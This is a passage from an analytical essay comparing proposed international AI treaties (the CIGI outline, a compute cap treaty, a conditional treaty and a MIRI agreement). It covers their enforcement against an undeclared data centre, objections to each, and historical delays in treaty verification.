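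Taiwan, the main source of AI chips, probably could not join as a state. The MIRI team suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. It is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### How the limits can change

Under the CIGI outline, a scientific commission keeps reassessing how dangerous each kind of system is, and a political council decides how much risk to accept. This means nobody has to amend a compute threshold when algorithms improve. But if the scientists disagree about a model's risk, governments may not know which rules apply to it.

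The draft by Scholefield and colleagues lets the safety institutes set and revise its threshold and decide how to calculate it. Technical staff could therefore respond quickly to a new training method, but governments may hesitate to let foreign officials tighten a limit on their companies. The draft does not specify whether the institutes would have to agree unanimously.

Miotti expects the limits to fall over time. The parties would review them at an annual conference in Geneva, starting a year after the treaty takes effect, and the future agency would later adjust them. But the treaty has no voting rule for the conference and no amendment procedure, so until the agency exists, a new limit might need every party's consent.

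The MIRI agreement has the fastest procedure for changing its rules. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the compute limits, the permitted number of chips or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block that approval.

### One undeclared data centre

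Suppose governments sign all four treaties on 1 January 2027, and two rival countries ratify them on 1 January 2028. If no other country has ratified the compute cap treaty earlier, it takes effect on 1 March 2028 under its 60-day rule. Assume the other three bind both countries from the day they ratify.

On 1 June 2028, 17 months after signature, one country obtains satellite images of an undeclared data centre in the other. The data centre seems to hold 10,000 chips like the H100. At 40% utilisation, the chips could exceed 10²⁴ operations in about three days.

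**The CIGI outline.** If only the general treaty is in force, the data centre breaks no rule, because the treaty doesn't require the host to declare it. The rival can raise the matter at the next conference of the parties. If the safety protocol is also in force, the host must cooperate with verification. The rival can take its images to the agency, the commission can assess the risk of any model in the data centre, and the council can impose sanctions. The outline gives no deadlines for these steps. If the protocol followed the general treaty as quickly as the ozone protocol followed its convention, it would take effect around October 2030, more than two years after the discovery. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want governments to adopt the protocol as soon as possible, so it could take effect much earlier.

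Under the **compute cap treaty**, the host has probably broken its duty to report large concentrations of chips, though it can argue about what counts as large. On 1 June the rival can use the treaty's hotline between leaders, demand an explanation and report its suspicions to the Security Council. The host must investigate credible threats itself. Nobody else may enter until the parties agree on the inspection protocol, which has no deadline. If the host is a permanent member of the Security Council, it can veto any action there. The host can also announce its withdrawal on 1 June and leave six months later.

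**The conditional treaty.** The rival can check customs and financial records for clues about who bought the chips. From 1 June it can also request a challenge inspection, but the draft does not specify who would approve the request or how soon the host must open the site. If inspectors find a model above the threshold, the safety institutes audit it. If the institutes consider the risk unacceptable, the host government must stop the project, even if the project is its own. The draft provides no penalty if the government refuses.

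**The MIRI agreement.** The deadline for registering chips passed on 30 April 2028, so the data centre is illegal even if its chips have never trained a model. On 1 June the rival sends its images to the technical body and requests a challenge inspection. The Executive Council may first ask for more information. If it approves the request the same day, the host must give access by 2 June. Meanwhile, officials from another party may search everyone who leaves, which inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may not do. The host could still delete a model within 24 hours, but the chips are enough to prove the violation, and it could hardly remove 10,000 of them unnoticed.

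Under the MIRI agreement, the council decides on inspections by consensus, so China and the United States can each block an inspection of a data centre on their own territory. Countries without a seat on the council have no such veto. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state has no vote. The MIRI agreement also requires the inspected country to approve the inspectors, which gives any host a way to delay them.

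The United States and China would therefore have to rely mostly on their own intelligence, the monitoring of declared sites, and whistleblowers, to whom other parties must offer asylum. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, but the other government would have to decide how to respond without evidence from inside the site. It could start with diplomacy and sanctions. If a country persists, the agreement allows "Protective Actions", which could include disabling its chips.

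### Objections and replies

Cass-Beggs and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objections to the CIGI plan. The verification methods it needs are not ready, and governments have little incentive to join institutions that limit what they may build. They reply that a core group could adopt the safety protocol first, and that the same institutions would suit either slow or fast progress. Most systems would need only national rules if AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, but even the joint laboratory would hold back if AI advanced quickly and nobody could control it. The plan is therefore adaptable, but a government that expects to win the race has no reason to sign the protocol.

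Miotti's compute cap treaty could take effect once any two states ratify it, for example Barbados and Norway. That would create a legal standard quickly, but it would not restrict the countries that train most frontier models. The ozone protocol, by contrast, could not take effect until large consumers of CFCs had joined. The compute cap treaty also has no trade measures against countries that stay out, whereas members of the MIRI agreement would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members.

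Another complaint about Miotti's limits is that compute is a poor measure of danger. The treaty calls the limits "imperfect proxies", and its annual reviews are meant to correct them. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit models' abilities directly, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training.

The conditional treaty instead relies on testing models during training, and these tests are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British safety institute's own view that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also discuss researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be of little use to a terrorist. Righetti suggests more convincing tests, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps people without training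 to make a biological weapon. Such a trial would take time, and the developer would have a strong reason to object to a pause based on weaker evidence.

Scholefield and colleagues combine model tests with safety cases and company audits. Inspectors can examine security and management with methods that other dangerous industries already use. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, so these audits do not determine whether a particular model should be paused.

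Other researchers think any AI treaty would take too long and prefer to strengthen voluntary standards and existing institutions. Scholefield and colleagues accept that governments may act only after a serious accident. They want companies to start reporting incidents now and cloud providers to start checking who their customers are, since neither step needs a treaty. They consider trade advantages and shared benefits the most promising ways to attract members, but include neither in their list of provisions.

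MIRI largely accepts the objections to its agreement's research ban and says such bans are normally a bad idea. But it argues that if governments limited only compute, better algorithms would eventually let ordinary computers train dangerous models, and officials would have to monitor those computers instead. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The argument is sound if small, unmonitored groups could otherwise make such discoveries. The ban would still be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because researchers can exchange ideas without moving any chips.

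Critics also worry that an authoritarian government could misuse the power to monitor computers and track scientists. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. They would limit the new powers by defining them narrowly and sharing control among several countries. Their argument will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon. Other readers will see a certain loss of freedom in exchange for a speculative benefit.

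Keeping the chips also creates a risk that a country that left the agreement could quickly resume training, whereas rebuilding a destroyed chip industry might take ten years or more. The MIRI team still wants to keep the chips because people can use them to run existing AI models. It would concentrate them in fewer places, partly so that other countries could disable them if necessary. Some governments may refuse to concentrate their chips after the attacks on Iran's declared nuclear sites.

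The agreement may also not suit the AI of a few years from now. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on training. They warned that if models became able to do much of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used them, which might be impossible.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for their plan, so they propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. They also describe registering chips in stages. Countries might declare sites with more than 100,000 chips within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 within the next 30 days, then move on to smaller sites. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but it would also give countries more time to hide chips.

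Scher and colleagues expect that separate agreements would probably cover different parts of their draft, much as governments created the nuclear inspection agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the American–Soviet missile limits separately. They think their compute limits and inspection details might belong outside the main agreement, as comparable details do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and included them mainly to make the draft concrete. Negotiators who followed this advice would have to decide whether the ban could take effect before the inspection agreements were ready.

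## The arguments about which should come first

If negotiators put an AI ban and its inspection rules in separate agreements, as the MIRI team expects, they will have to decide whether the ban should take effect before the rules are finished. Some people want the ban to take effect at once, and others want to wait until inspectors can start work. A third group would leave both agreements for later and begin with a small deal between the United States and China. All three groups can cite the same treaties, and they disagree mainly about how governments behave when nobody is checking and how long the world can wait for a ban.

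### The case for duties first

Villalobos and Maas argue in detail for starting with a framework convention, although they want it to contain some specific rules too. They worry, among other things, that AI law will split in two. The United States and its allies might agree on a treaty about model safety, with duties light enough to protect their lead. Countries that felt excluded might then write their own, perhaps under Chinese leadership, with stricter rules on risk and a strong duty to share AI's benefits. A convention with vaguer duties could include both groups and let them argue about the details inside it.

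A standing conference also guarantees each member a part in later talks, because powerful governments can't easily pick new partners for every subject. Countries care about being included. Brazil didn't join the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime until 2022, and India still hadn't joined in 2024, partly because neither had taken part in the negotiations.

Nobody knows what AI will be able to do in five years, so a detailed treaty written today could forbid the wrong things. Villalobos and Maas connect this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when it is new but hard to change by the time people understand its effects. A convention would let governments commit early and write the detailed rules once they know more.

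General wording can also last a long time. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has only about 350 words, and it went five decades without an amendment despite new chemical weapons. The much longer Chemical Weapons Convention needed new entries in its lists before states had to declare Novichok agents. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) uses Novichok and a "super tear gas" to study when new technologies disrupt existing law. But general wording only helps to settle whether a weapon is illegal, and the Geneva Protocol gave nobody the right to look for illegal weapons.

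Villalobos and Maas also suggest that almost any agreement may be better than leaving large parts of AI unregulated. General duties usually set a minimum and no maximum, so an ambitious government can go further at home. Villalobos and Maas admit that a reluctant government may do only the minimum. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts in response to warnings from technology executives. If urgency matters most, a convention of general duties has an advantage because governments could probably finish it soonest.

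### The case for verification from the start

Villalobos and Maas observe that treaties on weapons of mass destruction tend to specify how states will implement them, while most framework conventions do not. The Biological Weapons Convention is an exception among the weapons treaties. The stakes explain much of the difference. A country that cuts pollution while its neighbours cheat loses some money, but one that stops training better models while a rival continues could permanently lose a military advantage. Its government is therefore likely to refuse a strict duty or secretly prepare to break it.

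Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that countries whose participation is essential may reject strict rules if they doubt that others will comply, and the talks may then produce a looser agreement. Chayes and Chayes think a loose agreement can be the start of more serious work, but it can also stay loose. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that governments choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked. If so, negotiating a protocol with enforceable duties will be long and difficult.

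Negotiating the ban and the inspections together also gives supporters of inspections something to bargain with. They had this leverage in the chemical weapons talks but not in the later talks on biological weapons.

This approach has a serious practical weakness: the methods aren't ready. If Harack and colleagues are right that reliable records of chip use need about five years of work, a government that insists on complete verification would have to wait about five years for a treaty. It could settle for counting chips now, but it would then know little about how its rival was using its chips.

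### The case for a small deal first

The warning agreement that War on the Rocks describes would need only the United States and China to agree, so they could conclude it before anyone drafts a convention. Each country would declare its large training runs in advance, so neither would have to respond in a panic to a model it had not expected.

Some larger treaties, including the biological weapons ban, began as private bargains between the leading powers. But such bargains can remove checks that other countries want, as when the American and Soviet drafts of the ban left out a British proposal for investigations.

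In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, Lee (2026), a law professor in Seoul, suggests emergency channels as an even smaller first step. He thinks a global agreement could take years and that these channels may be the most governments can agree on for now. The US–China incident channel is one example, but it would not reveal a training run that either side wanted to hide.

Even the warning agreement would appeal more to the country that is behind in AI than to the leader. The two countries would also need help from those that host their companies' chips and cloud services. Otherwise a developer could split a training run across several countries, and neither government would see all of it. War on the Rocks presents the two-country version as a simplification and does not recommend adopting it as it stands.

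### Do unverified duties restrain anyone?

Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to keep their treaties, even without much threat of punishment. Officials don't have time to weigh the pros and cons again every time a rule applies, so they normally follow it. Their government has usually spent years adapting the treaty to its interests before signing. Officials also feel some obligation to obey the law, and anyone who proposes breaking a treaty has to persuade colleagues who expect to comply.

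Chayes and Chayes admit that statistics can't prove this assumption. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, and there is no sensible way to weigh the borders it respected against the ones it crossed. Chayes and Chayes think treaty violations usually result from vague wording, a lack of money or skills, or the time it takes to change an economy, and less often from deliberate cheating.

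The best example of deliberate cheating for those who want verification to come first also shows how a treaty can help. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences and allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States complained for years and linked the radar to progress on other agreements, while both countries stayed in the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to remove the radar. Without the treaty, the radar would have been legal and there would have been no violation to admit. But satellites may not be able to detect a secret AI training run as they could a radar of that size.

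Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states may keep their treaties mostly because they choose easy ones. They imagine a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75%, hears no more mistakes at concerts than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

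To compare treaties fairly, Downs and colleagues use the "depth" of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their illustrative model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by breaking its promise. The only penalty is that the other country stops cooperating for a while. A threat to stop for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and need longer penalties. Beyond a cut of about 37%, even the threat of a permanent end to cooperation would not deter cheating. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the same reasoning applies whenever the gain from cheating grows as the limits get stricter.

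Downs and colleagues find that many successful arms treaties were shallow. The first Soviet–American agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at about the number each side already had or was building. The second, in 1979, would have let the two countries' total nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. They also cite economists who concluded that polluters were already willing to make the cuts in the original Montreal Protocol. This example is less convincing when applied to the whole ozone agreement, because governments soon turned those cuts into a complete phase-out.

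The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much more demanding, and its members often broke it. It capped aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers at 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came to nearly 36,000. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret, and the United States failed to detect most of the violations. MIRI's researchers cite this treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below existing levels, but the undetected violations also make it a good argument for inspectors.

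Both groups of scholars want violations to be discovered. Chayes and Chayes doubt that sanctions work, but they recommend more openness, because a government gains less from cheating if it is likely to be caught. Their argument therefore supports treaties without strong sanctions, but not treaties without verification. Downs and colleagues think discovery matters because of how others will react. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes their finding that fear of punishment helped to keep some US–Soviet agreements that contained no formal penalties.

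They also admit that compliance does not guarantee success. Members of the international whaling convention fully obeyed its catch quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if its compute threshold were too high.

A duty to test models before release would be fairly shallow for countries whose leading companies already run such tests, and their governments might well comply with it without inspectors. A ban on training more capable models would be deep, and the countries that joined would have to give up something valuable every year.

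American missile defence tests in the 1980s show that an unverified duty can restrain a government without reassuring its rivals. The Reagan administration wanted to develop defences in space, and Congress insisted that the tests comply with the traditional reading of the 1972 treaty. The Pentagon set up a legal unit to check each planned test against detailed rules, which Chayes and Chayes say it applied conscientiously. But the rules were secret and often relied on design limits that outsiders couldn't necessarily observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. Lawyers inside an AI ministry could restrain their own government in the same way, but a rival government would have no reason to believe it.

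### Will the protocol come in time?

The record of later protocols is mixed. European and North American governments signed a general convention on air pollution in 1979, then agreed on limits for sulphur in 1985 and nitrogen oxides in 1988. The biodiversity convention took effect in 1993, and Villalobos and Maas calculate that its first two protocols entered into force 10 and 21 years later.

The table shows the time from the signing of each treaty to the date when its checks, or those of its protocol, began to apply. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that date is the deadline for the first inspection agreements, though some states missed it. The checks also differ in strength. For example, those in the ozone protocol relied on governments' own reports.

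| Treaty | Signed | When checks began to apply | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles | December 1987 | June 1988 | Under 6 months |
| START I | July 1991 | December 1994 | 3 years 4 months |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | July 1968 | March 1972 | 3 years 8 months |
| Ozone | March 1985 | January 1989 | 3 years 9 months |
| Chemical weapons | January 1993 | April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
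| Climate | June 1992 | February 2005, under the Kyoto Protocol | 12 years 8 months |
| Limit on underground nuclear tests | July 1974 | December 1990 | 16 years 5 months |
| Complete nuclear test ban | September 1996 | Sensors work, but nobody can inspect | 30 years so far |
| Conventional weapons | 1981 | No inspections | 45 years so far |
| Biological weapons | April 1972 | No inspections | 54 years so far |

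The ozone, non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties used three different designs, but each took about four years from signature to reach verification. The design had more effect on whether a treaty reached verification at all than on how quickly it did. Three of the treaties in the table still have no inspections after at least 30 years. Two of them left verification for later without a deadline, and the third gave 44 countries a veto.

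AI has recently been changing much faster than this. The research organisation METR measures progress by "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would double about seven times in the two and a half years between the Vienna Convention and the text of the Montreal Protocol. If a model could handle one-hour tasks when governments signed the convention, its successor could handle 128-hour tasks, or more than three weeks of full-time work, by the time they agreed on the protocol.

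This calculation is very uncertain. METR's longer record, from 2019 to 2025, gives a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, the same period contains only four doublings, and the one-hour model's successor could handle 16-hour tasks. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it couldn't confirm most of the later doublings in the faster example. Most of the tasks involve software, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. But even at the slower rate, only the intermediate-range missile treaty had its checks in place within one doubling.

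Supporters of duties first can fairly object that the table leaves out the years of negotiation before each treaty. Governments negotiated over chemical weapons for two decades before they signed a treaty, so verification from the start looks much slower if those years are counted. The UN also held its first conference on the ozone layer in 1977, eight years before the Vienna Convention, so a quick protocol may depend on years of earlier work. An AI convention could at least give governments a place to do that work.

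Villalobos and Maas share the concern about speed. They doubt that the world can safely begin with broad duties alone, because harm from AI might come sooner than harm from climate change, or be harder to repair. The missile treaty suggests that negotiators can finish complete inspection rules quickly when both leaders want an agreement. Those negotiators had an easier task, though, because missiles are easy to count. AI negotiators with the same political support would still have to wait for engineers to finish the inspection equipment.

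### Who joins?

Suppose, using invented figures, that one country has 60% of the world's AI compute, another has 20%, and 190 others share the rest. A convention ratified by the 190 would include almost every country but cover only 20% of the compute, while a treaty between the other two would cover 80%.

Suppose all 192 countries ratify the convention, but the two largest reject an optional protocol on inspections. The general duties apply to all the world's compute, but inspectors can examine only a fifth of it. The two governments also keep their votes at the convention's conference and can truthfully say they are parties to it.

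The United States used this freedom with Kyoto, and dozens of countries have used it with the nuclear Additional Protocol. Villalobos and Maas also cite a warning that the system may lose its coherence if states ratify different protocols with different reservations.

A wide convention still has advantages that the share of compute doesn't measure. Its members could stop a company from moving a banned project to a country with no rules, and they could share information about chip sales. They would also be more likely to accept rules they had helped write. As Chayes and Chayes explain, a treaty that aims for nearly universal membership may have to make allowances for countries without much money or expertise. The usual solution is to begin with modest duties and raise them as members gain experience.

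But wide negotiations can be slow, and a major power may reject the result. Governments negotiated the modern law of the sea for more than ten years. A group of landlocked and geographically disadvantaged states, including Hungary, Nepal and Bolivia, gained a strong position in the talks, which they would never have had in a private deal between the largest naval powers. A new American administration then refused to sign the final text.

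One answer is to drop the optional protocol and make inspections a condition of joining. A country with few chips would lose little by accepting inspections, because inspectors would have little reason to visit. The United States and China would face most of the inspections, so the requirement might keep out the two countries the treaty needs most. If they stayed out, the other members would at least find their refusal of verification harder to overlook than under an optional protocol.

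### Can a treaty bind states to the next step?

Governments can promise in one treaty to negotiate the next, as Villalobos and Maas suggest. Such a promise keeps verification on the agenda, but it can't make a government accept an inspection rule it dislikes.

A deadline would be stronger if missing it had consequences. The treaty could contain a standard inspection agreement that applies automatically to any member without its own agreement after 18 months. Such a rule would have closed, at least on paper, the gap that North Korea used for years. Alternatively, the limits on AI training could lapse for everyone unless a verification protocol was in force within three years. A government that valued the limits would then have a reason to finish the protocol, but one that disliked them would only have to wait for them to lapse.

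Interim declarations could start much sooner. Each government might report its large data centres and chip stocks within weeks of signing, before it accepts any visits. These reports would later give inspectors a baseline. Governments could also compare them with their own intelligence immediately, instead of waiting years for data as they did under the 1974 nuclear test treaty.

Declarations can be late or false, however. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully complied with the duty to report their CFC consumption. A group of experts found that most of those failing to report were developing countries without the necessary skills, and recommended helping them. The United States and China have the skills to count their largest data centres, but without inspectors, neither could be sure that the other had listed them all.

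Governments can also apply a treaty provisionally, which means following some or all of it before it formally takes effect. Syria did this with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors reached Damascus about two weeks before the convention became binding. Two AI powers could exchange declarations this way while their legislatures considered the treaty, though they would still need approval at home. A government can normally end provisional application by announcing that it no longer intends to join. It may also lack the legal power to make private companies admit inspectors until its legislature approves the treaty.

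A treaty can allow a majority vote to change numbers and technical details without new ratifications. Chayes and Chayes point out that treaty lawyers often put such matters in annexes for this reason. The International Civil Aviation Organization can change operating and safety rules by vote. Treaty bodies can also adapt a text by interpreting it. The International Monetary Fund used interpretation to settle whether it could attach economic conditions to its loans, a question of great importance to borrowers. An AI conference could use similar powers to lower a compute threshold or decide what counts as a single training run. But governments are much less likely to let a majority give foreign inspectors a new right to enter their laboratories.

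A preparatory commission can have inspectors ready on the day a treaty takes effect, as the one for the chemical weapons treaty did. But it cannot force the remaining countries to ratify, as the nuclear test ban's commission has found. An AI commission could probably test equipment on computing clusters, but only those that governments offered for trials.

Unlike the other clauses, trade measures give governments a reason to take the next step. Villalobos and Maas would let countries require AI developers to meet international standards before selling in their markets. Members could also reserve some of AI's benefits for countries that keep the rules, much as nuclear suppliers want safeguards before they sell a reactor. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr have proposed that middle powers act together, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). India, Japan, South Korea,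 Brazil, South Africa and the EU would open their combined markets only to companies that accept pre-release tests and independent audits.

Like President Macron's similar idea, this would pressure companies but do little about a military model that nobody intends to sell. Restrictions on chip sales would also affect secret government projects, which need chips too, but only if the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment took part. If the United States stayed out, the members would be trying to cut off one of their own main suppliers.
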